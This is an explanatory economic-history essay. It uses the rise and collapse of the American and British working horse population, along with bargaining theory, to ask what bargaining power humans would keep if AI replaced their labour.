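# What the collapse of the working horse population shows about displaced humans' bargaining power

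## What bargaining power is, and what a working horse had of it

In the nineteenth-century United States, horses and mules pulled ploughs, freight wagons, cabs and omnibuses. As late as 1910, after decades of rapid industrial progress, farming, transport and even war still depended on them, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Then the internal combustion engine spread. The MIT researchers Brynjolfsson and McAfee write in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that the number of horses fell by nearly 88 percent in just over half a century, to about three million in 1960.

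The economy once depended on working horses, but within two generations it no longer needed them. This raises the question of whether the same could happen to people if machines come to do their work more cheaply. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1983, and AI has revived the comparison. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) reported that the example of horses was among the most common replies he got after arguing that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, would not make human labour worthless.

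The comparison also appears in arguments about gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes this as humans losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation in each, without any sudden takeover. People cite the horse in this debate because horses benefited from new technology for a long time and then became obsolete. The Hoover Institution called that sequence a "proof of concept" when it announced a talk on the parallel.

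A party's bargaining power is the share of a joint gain it can secure, which depends on what it can withhold and how well it fares without a deal. What people could do for themselves if demand for their work did not last is a question of bargaining power. Whether that demand will last is a separate question, and many economists think the comparison with horses is a bad one. Horses "basically had one job", Albrecht (2026) wrote in *You are not a horse*, while people can move into work that machines have not taken over.

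### How a bargain divides a gain

Employers want labour for what it produces. In Albrecht's example, a restaurant hires waiters to get orders taken. Employers therefore care about the marginal product, the value that one more worker, animal or machine adds to output. If a farm grows $1,000 of grain with four horses and $1,150 with five, the fifth horse has a marginal product of $150. The farmer compares that with the horse's upkeep cost, which covers the feed, shelter and care that keep it alive and able to work. People have an upkeep cost too, though employers rarely see it as a separate bill.

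A machine is a substitute for a worker if it lowers demand for that worker, and a complement if it raises that demand. Which one it will be can be hard to predict, because a cheaper machine has opposing effects. Firms use fewer workers for each unit they make, but the product gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it, and the extra output needs workers. A speaker at the Hoover Institution explained that railways and steamships took long-distance hauling away from horses, yet demand for horses rose because the volume of traffic grew so much.

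The remaining term is the fallback, which is what a party gets if there is no deal. Economists usually call it the "outside option"; CORE Econ's open textbook chapter *The importance of options outside of the game* also gives "reservation option" and "next-best alternative". A worker's fallback might be another job, unemployment benefit or moving in with family, and an employer's might be another worker or a machine.

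With these pieces the division of a gain becomes a calculation. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers will settle on the split that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks, and Ehud Kalai later added weights for unequal bargainers, a history that Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, sets out before applying the theory to humans and AI. For a wage, the two sides choose the pay that maximises

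(pay − worker's fallback)^b × (joint output − pay − employer's fallback)^(1 − b)

and the solution is

**worker's pay = worker's fallback + b × (joint output − worker's fallback − employer's fallback)**

Each side first gets its fallback, and the two then divide what remains. The worker's share of that remainder is b, a number between 0 and 1. Labour economists often call b alone the worker's bargaining power. A broader definition that includes the fallbacks suits the horse better, because the engine weakened the horse's position by improving the owner's fallback.

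Suppose a worker and an employer can produce 100 together, the worker's fallback is 20, and the worker's share of the gain, b, is 0.5. If the employer could make 40 without this worker, the gain to share is 100 − 20 − 40 = 40, so the worker gets 20 plus half of 40, which is 40. Now suppose machines come on the market that let the employer make more without the worker.

| Employer's fallback | Gain to divide | Worker gets | Employer gets |
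|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 70 | 10 | 25 | 75 |
| 85 | none | 20 (no deal) | 85 |

In the last row the fallbacks add up to 105, more than the pair can produce, so no wage suits both of them, even though the worker is as good at the job as before. Tougher negotiating would not have restored the wage either, because pay cannot exceed output minus the employer's fallback, whatever b is. With the employer's fallback at 70, a worker who captured the entire gain would get 30, less than the 40 that an even split paid before the machine arrived.

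A worker's pay also depends on what they could get elsewhere, so a worker with almost no share of the gain can still be well paid if they have a good alternative. In an example from CORE Econ's *Changing the rules*, the employer makes the first offer and keeps nearly all the gain, so b is close to zero. The worker could get 50 elsewhere and accepts 51. When the worker's fallback rises to 80, the employer has to offer 81, and its own payoff drops from 169 to 139. Training, a better employer in the next town or more generous unemployment insurance could each raise the fallback.

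Actual wages follow the formula only loosely. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues studied four Austrian reforms between 1976 and 2001 that raised unemployment benefits for some workers but not others. Under the formula, each extra dollar of benefits should have raised employed workers' wages by 24 to 48 cents. The measured effect was less than one cent, and the data ruled out anything above three. Perhaps workers' relevant fallback is a rival job offer, which benefits do not affect. Or perhaps neither side believes a threat to walk out for good, and the real threat is to prolong the talks.

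The Austrian reforms changed the workers' fallback, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a machine improves the employer's. They are still a good reason to trust the direction of the numbers in the table more than their size. The value of b is another. Jäger and colleagues put it at about 0.1, based on studies of how far firms share extra profits with staff. At that value, the worker in the example starts on 24, and the machine that raises the employer's fallback to 70 lowers the wage by only 3, because most of it was already fallback.

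### What a horse could do about its terms

A person who dislikes the terms can leave, or can strike with others, in which case the employer loses output until the strike ends. Property improves its owner's fallback by providing income that does not come from the employer. Voters can change the rules of bargaining for everybody, for instance by setting a minimum wage. Force, or a believable threat of it, worsens the other side's fallback. People who can do little for themselves, such as small children, may have somebody to speak for them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee picked out owning capital, voting and revolting as the differences between people and horses that would matter most if work ran out.

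A horse can run away, but it cannot get better terms by leaving, because the law treats it as someone's property. Animals are personal property in all fifty states, according to The Horse's *Animals as Property*, an excerpt from a book on equine law, and they count as "goods" under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales. A horse that strays still belongs to its owner, unlike a captured wild animal, which at common law belongs to nobody once it regains its freedom. Ownership also meant that when two firms competed for a horse, they bid up the price paid to its seller, whereas competition for a free worker bids up her wage.

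Horses do refuse work by balking and kicking, and a driver has to take account of it, but they could not stop together and hold out for terms. The owner of a stubborn horse lost only that horse's work until he sold it and bought another. A draught horse is far stronger than the man holding the reins, but its strength gave it no bargaining power for much the same reason. Brynjolfsson and McAfee write that horses accepted their fate "with not a murmur of protest (as far as we can tell)".

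A horse could not vote or own anything. The closest a horse can come to having wealth is a trust, which still depends on people. In Oregon, for example, one person can set aside money for an animal's care, and another person enforces the terms.

That leaves advocates, and an Oregon lawsuit shows how far they can get in court. In 2017 a rescue group took in a horse about 300 pounds underweight, with frostbite injuries that would need costly care for life. The owner pleaded guilty to criminal neglect and agreed to repay the group's costs up to that July. The following year the group's director, Kim Mosiman, sued for later costs and for pain and suffering, naming the horse, Justice, as the plaintiff. The trial court dismissed the case. The state's Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal in *Justice v. Vercher* (2022), published by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, and Oregon's Supreme Court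 declined to review it.

The judges held that only human beings and entities that legislatures create, such as corporations, can sue in Oregon, and they found that this had always been so. Laws against cruelty put duties on owners but give the animal no rights of its own. The judges also doubted that anybody could truly represent a horse. They wrote that it is reasonable to presume a neglected horse wants food, but it does not follow that it wants to sue for damages, and a person who claims to speak for it "necessarily projects an assumed interest onto the animal". They left it open to the legislature to change the law. ABA Journal's *Animal Law* reported that the Oregon Farm Bureau Federation joined the state's cattle and dairy associations in a brief against the claim.

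A horse's "wage", then, was its keep. The owner decided how much hay and oats it got, based mostly on what kept it fit to pull, and he kept everything it produced beyond that. In the formula, b was zero. The horse hardly controlled its fallback either, since the owner also decided what happened to an animal without work and whether it would breed. Mohseni stresses that in bargaining theory a party is assured of only its fallback, and that a stronger partner can push that fallback below what the weaker one had before they met. Domestic animals are an extreme case, because the stronger side sets the terms they live on.

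### Being needed is not the same as being able to withhold

Horses were still important to their owners. In 1910 a farmer without a team could not plough. But his need gave the horse no bargaining power, because that requires somebody who can refuse to supply what the other side needs and cannot easily get elsewhere.

Mohseni proves a version of this for people dealing with a powerful AI. If the AI depends on some input, and several identical human groups can each supply it, the groups undercut one another until each gets only its fallback, no matter how badly the AI needs the input. A coalition that controls the whole supply can do better. The proof assumes that suppliers at least try to bargain, which horses did not do.

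Being needed gave the horse some protection, because an owner who starved a working animal lost its work. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made the same point about citizens and their governments in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." But such protection comes from the other party's self-interest, and the protected party cannot prolong it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said it would run out for human workers when machines can do everything they do for less than it costs to feed them. For a horse, that point came when an engine could do its hauling for less than the cost of its keep.

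People's other means of leverage depend to varying degrees on their being needed. Strikes depend on it almost entirely, and Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once employers can use AI instead. People can threaten force even if nobody wants their labour, though in Mohseni's model the harm they can threaten matters less as the other side's output grows. Shares pay dividends to people nobody would hire, and a retired person's vote counts as much as a surgeon's. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such rights would remain effective in a society that no longer depended on human work.

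## 1840 to 1915: engines spread and horses multiplied

The railway between Liverpool and Manchester opened in September 1830 and ruined the coach trade on that route almost at once. The train took an hour and three-quarters where the coach had taken four hours, and an inside seat cost five shillings instead of ten. One early passenger, whose account appears in The National Archives' *What was rail travel like in 1830?*, asked the man beside him, "Where now are the labours of the horse". Earlier in 1830, the two towns had been linked by 29 coaches a day, 22 regular and about seven occasional. By 1832, according to Annual Register's *The benefits of railways*, only one was left, and it mostly carried parcels.

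He had good reason to ask, but the number of horses rose for the next seventy years, in Britain and even more in the United States.

### Cheap long hauls made more short ones

Something similar had already happened with canals. When canal building took off in England around 1750, total demand for horses held steady or grew, even though a horse on a towpath can pull about fifty times the load it can pull in a cart. Some observers had expected carriers to need far fewer horses, but they assumed a fixed amount of freight, and cheap transport led people to ship many more goods. It is hard to say whether the canal routes themselves ended up with more horses than the old roads.

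Railways created work for horses, even though locomotives needed none on the line. Nearly everything that went by rail needed a horse and cart at both ends of the trip, and railway companies tended to own the largest herds in nineteenth-century cities (Morris, 2007, *From Horse Power to Horsepower*). In ten big American cities, the number of teamsters, the men who drove the wagons, rose 328 percent between 1870 and 1900, while the population rose 105 percent. In 1930 the London and North Eastern Railway still had 5,000 horses alongside its 7,000 steam locomotives, according to the historian David Edgerton (2008).

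A made-up example shows what has to happen for horses to come out ahead. Suppose that moving one load between two towns takes ten days of horse work on the road and two days of carting at the ends. A hundred loads then take 1,200 horse-days. A railway takes over the road stretch, so each load now needs only the two days of carting, and a hundred loads need 200. Horses get their 1,200 days back only if traffic grows to 600 loads. In general, horse work increases if

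**growth in traffic > (long haul + short haul) ÷ short haul**

with both hauls measured in horse-days per load. Here the right-hand side is 12 ÷ 2, so traffic has to grow more than sixfold. That is a lot, but cheap transport also brings in loads that nobody would have sent before, and those need carting too. The railway was a substitute for the horse on the long haul and a complement on the short one.

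By the same formula, the horse's position depended on machines being unable to do most of the carting. If a machine could do that too, the short haul left to horses would shrink towards zero, and the growth in traffic needed to compensate would be larger than any trade boom could supply.

Many places lost horses even while the total rose. Doncaster, a staging town on the coach road north, had 258 horses in 1839 and 60 in 1845, after the railway came. Property there lost a quarter or more of its value. In London, the number of omnibuses rose from 600 in 1839 to 1,300 in 1850. The coach owner George Sherman had guessed in 1839 that omnibuses and cabs would employ as many horses as the coaches ever had.

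The omnibus, a large horse-drawn coach on a fixed route, carried people on trips that most had previously walked. According to Morris, a typical American line used eleven horses per vehicle per day. Putting the vehicles on rails doubled the load each horse could pull, but it didn't reduce the need for horses, because fares fell and ridership grew. By 1890 New Yorkers were taking 297 horsecar rides per person per year.

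On farms, horses pulled the new machines. Steel ploughs, double-wide harrows and combines let one worker with a team do what had taken thirty people, according to Billings Farm & Museum's *The Rise of Draft Horses* (2020), and farmers bought Belgian and Percheron stallions to breed animals heavy enough for the work. According to USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), American farms had 17 acres of improved land for each work animal in 1850 and 23 in 1900, so each animal was covering about a third more ground. But total improved land grew from 113 million acres to 414 million over the same period, so farmers still needed far more animals.

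Horse numbers grew partly because horses replaced oxen. Collins estimates in *The latter-day history of the draught ox in England, 1770–1964* that England had some 200,000 working oxen around 1800, perhaps 12 to 15 percent of the animals at work on its farms. At least three-quarters were gone by 1850, mainly because horses were quicker and could do more kinds of work. American farms had 2.25 million working oxen in 1860 and half that number in 1890.

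### How many horses there were

The American census counted 4.34 million horses and mules in 1840. The total was about 24.6 million by 1900, 5.7 times as many, and 27.5 million by 1910. The usual "sixfold" figure slightly overstates the rise, because the 1900 total includes about three million animals kept off farms, such as in city stables, which the 1840 census did not count separately. The number on farms alone rose fivefold.

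British numbers are less reliable. The often-quoted peak of 3.25 million working horses in 1901 comes from Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2006), which cites Thompson's *Nineteenth-Century Horse Sense* (1976). Clark gives the figure for "England", but it more likely covers all of Great Britain, since Austen's *Changes through the ages* (2024) puts the late Victorian total for the entire United Kingdom at more than three million. Austen counts only "at least one million" of those as working animals, so Clark's figure may include horses kept for riding or private carriages. The 1901 farm census found only 1.51 million horses in Great Britain, according to Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census*, so more than half of Clark's 3.25 million must have been kept off farms.

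Clark's own introduction is hard to reconcile with a peak in 1901, because it describes about a million horses at work in Britain in the early nineteenth century and most of them gone a hundred years later. It is still safe to say that numbers rose. The number of horses in the farm census grew by a fifth between 1871 and 1901, and the number in transport roughly quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, an estimate that also goes back to Thompson. Much of the growth was therefore in towns and on the roads, where the railways were creating work for horses.

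During the boom years, when engines were still creating more work for horses, the demand benefited sellers but did not improve the horses' treatment. One London railway company paid £44 10s for a horse in the late 1860s and £54 17s for the same type five years later. Yet Morris writes that the average streetcar horse had a life expectancy of barely two years, because city land for stables was so expensive that owners did better to wear out a few horses quickly than to keep more and work them gently.

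### The epidemic of 1872

In the autumn of 1872 an illness, probably equine influenza, stopped horses from working in North America. It began on farms outside Toronto in late September, and on the 30th a veterinary surgeon, Andrew Smith, found fourteen sick horses in one city stable. Toronto had nearly 2,000 horses, and Kheraj's *The Great Epizootic of 1872-73* cites a farming paper's estimate that at least two-thirds of them caught the disease within two days.

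The disease then spread by rail, as trains carried live horses from city to city. Kheraj's maps, built from more than 480 newspaper accounts and reports, show it reaching the big rail centres first and the small towns between them afterwards. New York, Boston, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Chicago all had it within about a month. Washington tried to ban Canadian horses, but too late, according to The Conversation's *How a flu virus shut down the US economy in 1872*. The disease reached San Francisco in April 1873. Kheraj counts 164 affected cities and towns in all. Andrews (2025), in *Remembering and Forgetting the Great Horse Flu of 1872–1873*, estimates that 90 to 99 percent of the horses, mules and donkeys in its path fell sick and that between 1 and 4 percent of those died.

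Most of the animals lived, but they could not work for some weeks. Toronto's horses were off work for more than two weeks. Bloomington, Illinois, was quiet for several weeks, and an old resident of Indianapolis remembered 35 years later that the city had been at rest for almost a month. The disease arrived at different times, so each place had its own shutdown and the entire continent was never without working horses at once.

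Streetcar service was usually the first to stop. New Yorkers had been taking about 100 million horse-drawn trips a year, but by the end of the first working week of the outbreak, half the streetcars and nearly all the private carriages were off the road, according to the Gotham Center's *The Great Epizootic of 1872*. Detroit lost every streetcar route but one. At Montreal's port, thousands of tons of coal and boxed goods waited for carts, and Boston's brick companies could not make deliveries, which delayed builders. When a fire broke out in Boston that November, there were no horses to pull the fire engines, and much of the downtown burned. Kheraj treats the epidemic as part of the cause.

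The disease also threatened steam power. A New York Times article of 1 November, reproduced by the Long Riders Guild Academic Foundation, warned that coal for the locomotives could not be moved out of the mines without horses. The forecast was made in a panic, but locomotives did depend on horses for their coal. In London, which the disease had not reached, The Spectator wrote that a fortnight without horses would leave the city "at its wits' end".

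With horses sick, Cleveland hitched oxen and mules to its streetcars. Men pulled wagons themselves in Rochester and Chicago, and a Memphis paper described teams of Black men hauling them in relays. Indianapolis residents read advice to stock up on coal and wood before the disease arrived. Savannah's local newspaper denied that the city had a problem, for fear of losing trade to Charleston, and kept playing it down after the streetcars had stopped.

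Prices also rose during the shortage, and the gain went, as usual, to the horses' owners. Toronto cab drivers who still had a healthy horse raised their fares, and newspapers in Richmond and Montreal accused the carters of extortion.

To a passerby, the horse sickness of 1872 would have looked much like a strike. When London's cab drivers stopped work in July 1853, the city came close to a standstill, but the drivers had chosen to stop and could offer to start again in return for something. The sick horses made no demand, so their owners had nothing to concede and could only wait for the coughing to end. Many owners rested their animals, since a horse that went back to work too soon might relapse, as HistoryNet notes. Being needed gave those horses some protection, though in New York some drivers kept using sick horses until the animals could no longer work.

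Reformers and inventors drew conclusions from the epidemic. According to The Conversation, the epidemic strengthened the young campaign against cruelty to animals. It may also have hastened the horse's replacement, though that is less certain. The historian Ernest Freeberg, quoted in Splice Today's *The Forgotten Impact of Horse Flu*, says the crisis lasted just long enough for transit companies to bring new machines into the city and give "the future a test run". Humane societies encouraged this because horseless streetcars would spare horses from exhaustion.

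It was little more than a trial. Electric streetcars did not succeed until the late 1880s, about fifteen years later, and most cities kept some horse lines for another two decades. The census shows that American farms had 45 percent more horses in 1880 than in 1870. The epidemic gave people a reason to want a substitute, but they bought more horses until one worked.

### What people expected by 1915

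Americans still remembered the horse epizootic of 1872 when they made predictions about the motor car. Andrews reports that in 1895 a Knoxville newspaper predicted that within a decade every man would drive himself and "lame horses and epizootic" would be a thing of the past.

Six years later another outbreak hit the horses of the New York area, and the newspapers took the opposite view. The Boston Globe admitted that electricity had taken some of the horse's work but observed that neither the trolley nor the automobile had displaced it. The Boston Evening Transcript went further, arguing that business had grown so much that a shortage of horses was as paralysing as ever. This was a fair description of 1901. Long-distance coaches had gone and electric trams were taking over the streetcar lines, but there were still more horses than before because growing trade kept creating more work that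 only a horse could do.

The number of horses on American farms peaked in 1915, at more than 21 million by Edgerton's figures. That same year, the farm-machinery maker International Harvester published *Farm Power*, a book meant to sell tractors. According to Gas Engine Magazine's *Tractors Get the Nod Over Horses in 1915* (1980), the company still told farmers that "some horses will always have to be kept", especially in the corn belt. Prairie Farmer magazine also reassured its readers, and suggested that a tractor would relieve the horse of heavy burdens and keep it in better spirits.

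A salesman had an obvious motive for saying this, since a farmer fond of his team might buy a tractor more readily if he could keep some of the horses. But it was also a sensible judgement of the tractors of the day, which were huge, good at ploughing and useless for weeding between rows of growing corn. The horses that stayed would do "the light jobs", which, like the short haul, were tasks the engine could not yet do. The assurance held as long as that remained true. The rest of the book's advice was to sell the other horses and put the money towards the tractor.

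## 1915 to 1960: how fast horses disappeared from cities and farms

In 1940, 25 years after International Harvester told farmers they would always have to keep some horses, seven in ten American farms still had a horse or mule. But the total farm herd had shrunk by almost half since its peak, which *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) puts at 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918. The number of animals old enough to work, which USDA counts from age three, didn't peak until 1923, at 20.7 million, because the last big crops of foals were still growing up.

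*The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) gives the number of animals from 1920 on. Olmstead and Rhode estimate how much of the pulling power available on farms came from tractors.

| Year | Farm horses and mules | Average loss per year since the row above | Yearly rate of decline | Tractors' share of draft power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 26.7 million | | | |
| 1920 | 25.7 million | 0.49 million | 1.9% | 11% |
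| 1930 | 19.1 million | 0.66 million | 2.9% | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 0.46 million | 2.7% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 0.67 million | 6.0% | 88% |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | 0.55 million | 10.0% | 97% (in 1960) |

Csorba, an economist at USDA, wrote that the decline had grown more and more pronounced, with the herd shrinking by 44 percent between 1920 and 1940, 46 percent in the next ten years and 57 percent in the eight after that. The percentage rose because farms lost a similar number of animals each year from an ever smaller herd. The annual loss was no larger in the 1950s than in the 1920s. Between 1920 and 1940 the herd shrank by 3 percent a year, which could happen simply because farmers bred fewer foals.

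The yearly loss was smallest in the 1930s, when the Depression slowed the spread of tractors, and largest in 1946, when farms lost 979,000 animals. The economic historian White notes that wartime shortages of steel and rubber had limited tractor production, so many farmers who wanted a tractor had to wait until the war ended.

### Why the counts differ

Other writers give different peaks, often because they count different animals. Edgerton's peak of 1915 is for horses alone. Mule numbers kept rising, from 4.2 million on farms in 1910 to 5.4 million in 1920 by USDA's count, while the number of farm horses fell from 19.83 million to 19.77 million. Some writers use "horses" to mean both animals. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's figure of three million for 1960 matches the 3.09 million horses and mules listed for that year in Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007).

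Totals also depend on who counted the animals and whether they included those kept off farms. The census asked farmers every five or ten years, in different months, while USDA estimated the herd as of 1 January each year. USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products* gives an estimate of 14.5 million for January 1940 and a census count of 13.9 million for that April. USDA also revised its estimates, and those it published in 1925 put the peak in 1919.

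Mixing estimates with census counts can distort the trend. Kilby's table uses an estimate for 1915 and a census count for 1920, so the herd appears to shrink by 1.3 million animals in those five years. The estimates alone show a loss of about 0.75 million.

### City horses went first

The number of horses and mules off the farm, most of them in cities and mines, fell 89 percent in fifteen years, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925, according to estimates that Olmstead and Rhode take from a USDA official. The number on farms took about forty years to fall by the same percentage.

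The 1925 figure is the doubtful one. A Time article from about that year still allowed for "the usual number of horses, 1,800,000, in cities". That sounds like a customary allowance rather than a count, and the amount of land used to grow the animals' feed supports the lower number. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that animals off the farm ate the crops from 14 million acres in 1915 and 2 million in 1930. If the acreage per animal stayed the same, only about half a million animals were left in 1930. This is a weak check, though, because the acreage may have been calculated from the head counts.

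Around 130,000 horses worked in Manhattan in 1900, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *In The City*. Chicago still had so many in 1916 that the city carted away more than 9,000 carcasses that year. On 20 December 1922, a Brooklyn fire company drove its team to Borough Hall for a ceremony at which a motor engine replaced the horses, according to Microsoft's *The Day the Horse Lost Its Job*. Evans's *Horses on Farms Today* (1951) reports that horses drew 77 percent of the vehicles entering the City of London, the financial district, in 1911 and fewer than 1 percent by about 1949.

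City horses were easier to replace than farm horses because nearly all of them did the same job. They pulled loads along hard roads on the short hauls that the railways had left to them, and a lorry could do that too. City horses also wore out quickly, so their owners had to choose between another horse and a motor within a few years, while a farmer could put off the choice for a decade. In British towns, the last to give up horses were breweries, railways and the roundsmen who delivered goods such as milk from door to door.

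### How tractors reached the light jobs

A farm horse did a dozen jobs, and manufacturers needed some 35 years to build a tractor that could do nearly all of them. The first petrol tractors went on sale in 1902 and weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds. Their obvious use was ploughing. White reports that ploughing took about 60 percent of the power a wheat crop needed in a year, and that many farmers kept one or two extra horses just for this work.

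The Fordson, which Henry Ford introduced in 1917, was the first mass-produced tractor. It was small enough for ordinary farms, pulled ploughs and harrows well, and could also handle mowers and reapers. In 1922 Ford cut the price from $625 to $395. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) reports that three out of four tractors sold in the United States in the early 1920s were Fordsons. However, the Fordson sat too low to pass over a growing crop, so farmers could not use it to weed between rows of corn or cotton.

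This limitation kept a great many horses at work. Gross cites a 1922 study by Gunlogson, who found that tractors of this type could do 77 percent of the field operations in growing small grains such as wheat, but only 38 percent in row crops. Five or six horses could do all the work on a typical corn farm, and the work the tractor couldn't do still took four to six. A corn farmer who bought a tractor would have to pay for it and still feed nearly all his horses, so Gunlogson concluded that the purchase did not make economic sense.

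So a machine that did more than a third of the work replaced almost no horses. The number of horses a farm needed depended on the most demanding job that still required them. On wheat farms that job had been ploughing, which the Fordson could do. On corn farms it was cultivation, the repeated weeding between the rows, and until a machine could do that, the farmer's alternative to keeping horses was hardly better than before.

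International Harvester developed the Farmall, a tractor with high clearance and small front wheels that could plough, mow and also drive through standing corn. The company built about 200 prototypes in 1924 and began selling it widely the next year. Gross reports that executives voted in 1921 to stop funding the project, which continued only because the firm's president set money aside for it. Ford had no such project. Gross estimates that if tractors had spread through the corn counties as fast as through the wheat counties, about a quarter more Midwestern farms would have had one by 1930. The slow development of a suitable tractor probably kept the Corn Belt's horses working for a few more years.

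Gross tests this account with census data from about a thousand Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with a tractor rose by 0.4 percentage points more for every extra percentage point of farmland in wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed, and the corn counties caught up. Counties that grew mostly hay followed in the 1940s. In the 1940 census, farmers also reported the age of their newest tractor. Many of those in wheat counties dated from before 1930, while farmers in corn counties had mostly bought theirs after 1935.

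The historian Sally Clarke argued instead that Corn Belt farmers of the 1920s wanted tractors but could not borrow the money until the New Deal stabilized prices and credit. Gross answers that around 80 percent of Midwestern farms had a car by 1930 but only 25 percent had a tractor, and that farmers in the Dakotas led in buying tractors even though close to half of mortgages there ended in foreclosure. His results also hold when he controls for farm size, debt, interest rates and New Deal spending. Credit surely mattered to individual buyers, but it does not explain why wheat farmers adopted tractors first.

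In about 1922, International Harvester began offering the power take-off, a shaft turned by the tractor's engine that drives the machine behind it. Until then, a mower or binder got its power from a wheel rolling along the ground, so it worked equally well behind a team or a tractor. Horses could not run equipment designed around the shaft. White adds that they could not have efficiently powered the later corn pickers, cotton pickers and self-propelled combines either.

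Rubber tyres, available from 1932, made the tractor useful for hauling, which had been the horse's job even on farms that ploughed by machine. They also let farmers drive between scattered fields, and in some work they raised pulling efficiency by as much as half. Within six years, 95 percent of new American tractors had them. John Deere's power lift spared farmers from raising the implement by hand at every turn. Then, in the late 1930s, Ford began selling tractors with Harry Ferguson's three-point hitch, which kept the plough level over uneven ground.

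Olmstead and Rhode point out that nobody has measured how much each of these improvements contributed. The evidence is the opinion of engineers who used the machines and the speed with which farmers bought them. General-purpose tractors like the Farmall went from nothing in 1923 to 38 percent of tractor sales in 1935 and 85 percent in 1940.

Farms' total draft power meanwhile rose from 19.5 million horsepower in 1910 to 89.3 million in 1960, on roughly the same area of harvested crops. In the nineteenth century, growth like this had created work for more horses because machines could do only part of the job. This time tractors supplied all of the increase, and animal power fell from 19.5 million horsepower to 3 million.

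### Farms that kept both

For a long time, most farmers who bought a tractor also kept horses. In 1940, four-fifths of American farms with a tractor still had horses or mules. The share of all farms with both rose from 19 percent that year to 25 percent in 1945. In the states from North Dakota to Kansas and Missouri, it reached 53 percent. The share of farms with a tractor but no horses or mules rose from 4.5 percent in 1940 to 38 percent by 1954.

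Evans describes farms where horses and tractors were complements, and explains why a farmer might want both. A tractor's power was all in one machine, which could do only one job at a time. At harvest, carts had to shuttle steadily between the field and the stackyard, and if the only tractor was busy elsewhere, the workers stood idle. Two horses could keep the carts moving at little cost. Horses could also work on ground too wet for a tractor and fill in if it broke down. For jobs with constant stopping and starting, such as taking fodder to cattle, a tractor was hardly faster.

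Horses still complemented tractors, but in fewer and fewer jobs. Evans followed the horses on 26 farms in the English East Midlands for a year from the autumn of 1948, and on 22 farms the year after. The average horse worked 619 hours in the first year and 533 in the second, and 62 percent of that time went on carting. Six horses on three of the farms averaged 77 hours in the second year, or about two weeks' work. Tractors were taking over even carting, as the number of tractor trailers in England and Wales rose from 79,000 in 1946 to 221,000 in 1950.

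The American pattern was similar. In a 1956 survey that Csorba describes, about a third of farms had used a horse or mule for at least one day of farm work that year, but two-thirds of those had used their animals for fewer than ten days. Horse-drawn machines still planted 12 percent of the corn and cotton acreage on farms with planters and ploughed 9 percent of the land worked with mouldboard ploughs. Around 15 percent of farm horses and mules did no farm work at all. Counts of animals therefore understate how fast the work disappeared.

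Farmers who used horses also depended on equipment and tradesmen that were disappearing. When a horse-drawn drill wore out, the farmer bought one for the tractor, which left less for the horses to pull. In the wet spring of 1951, Evans writes, many English farmers would have been glad to sow with horses but no longer had the drills. Village blacksmiths were retiring without successors, and getting a horse shod was a nuisance when the nearest smith was miles away. Some people in Britain wanted to keep horses in case a war cut off imported oil. Evans took the argument seriously but noted that breeding and training enough animals would take years, so their value as an emergency reserve was already fading.

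### Britain changed late and then quickly

England and Wales had almost a million working farm horses in 1910 and 549,000 in 1939. For most of that time tractors had little to do with the decline, as there were fewer than 20,000 of them in 1930. Evans attributes the earlier losses mainly to motor lorries on the roads and to farmers ploughing less land. During the Second World War, farmers used tractors to plough nearly four million extra acres within three years. By 1950 there were about 259,000 farm tractors, five times as many as in 1939, and only 289,000 working horses. Allowing for the extra ploughed land, each added tractor was associated with the loss of about three horses.

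Evans estimated that horses supplied 69 percent of the draught power on English and Welsh farms in 1925, 39 percent in 1939 and 5 percent in 1950. This would put Britain slightly behind the United States in replacing horses in 1939 and ahead of it in 1950. But these percentages measure available power, and tractors seldom run at full power. In 1937 another British writer still described the horse as the main source of power on farms and the tractor as a supplement. By a United Nations estimate for 1948–49, which counted a tractor as only six horses, animals supplied 23 percent of Britain's draught power. By the same estimate, they supplied 86 percent of draught power worldwide and nearly all of it in the Far East, mostly from cattle and buffalo.

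### Why the American South kept its mules

Farms in the northern United States lost half of their horses and mules between 1920 and 1940, while those in the South lost only a third. Over those twenty years, the number in Iowa fell from 1.47 million to 774,000, while the number in Mississippi fell only from 523,000 to 446,000. By 1950, Mississippi had one and a half times as many as Iowa. In 1940, tractors supplied 31 percent of draft power in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi combined, compared with 65 percent nationally.

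Tractors came late to the South partly because the early machines did not suit Southern cotton farms. Cotton grows in rows, so the Fordson was little help in weeding it, and the Farmall was too large and expensive for a farm that a single mule could work. White dates the start of the tractor's spread in the South to 1934, when International Harvester brought out a smaller model that pulled one plough and could replace one animal.

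Small farms were another obstacle to tractors. A study of North Carolina's coastal plain in 1943 found that a tractor could cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half compared with mules. But Csorba explains that a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco could not spread the price of a tractor and its implements over enough land unless he also ploughed for his neighbours. Labour was also cheap in the South, so saving workers' time was worth less. No machine could pick cotton on a large scale until after the Second World War, so landowners who needed many workers for the autumn harvest had less reason to do without them, or their mules, in the spring.

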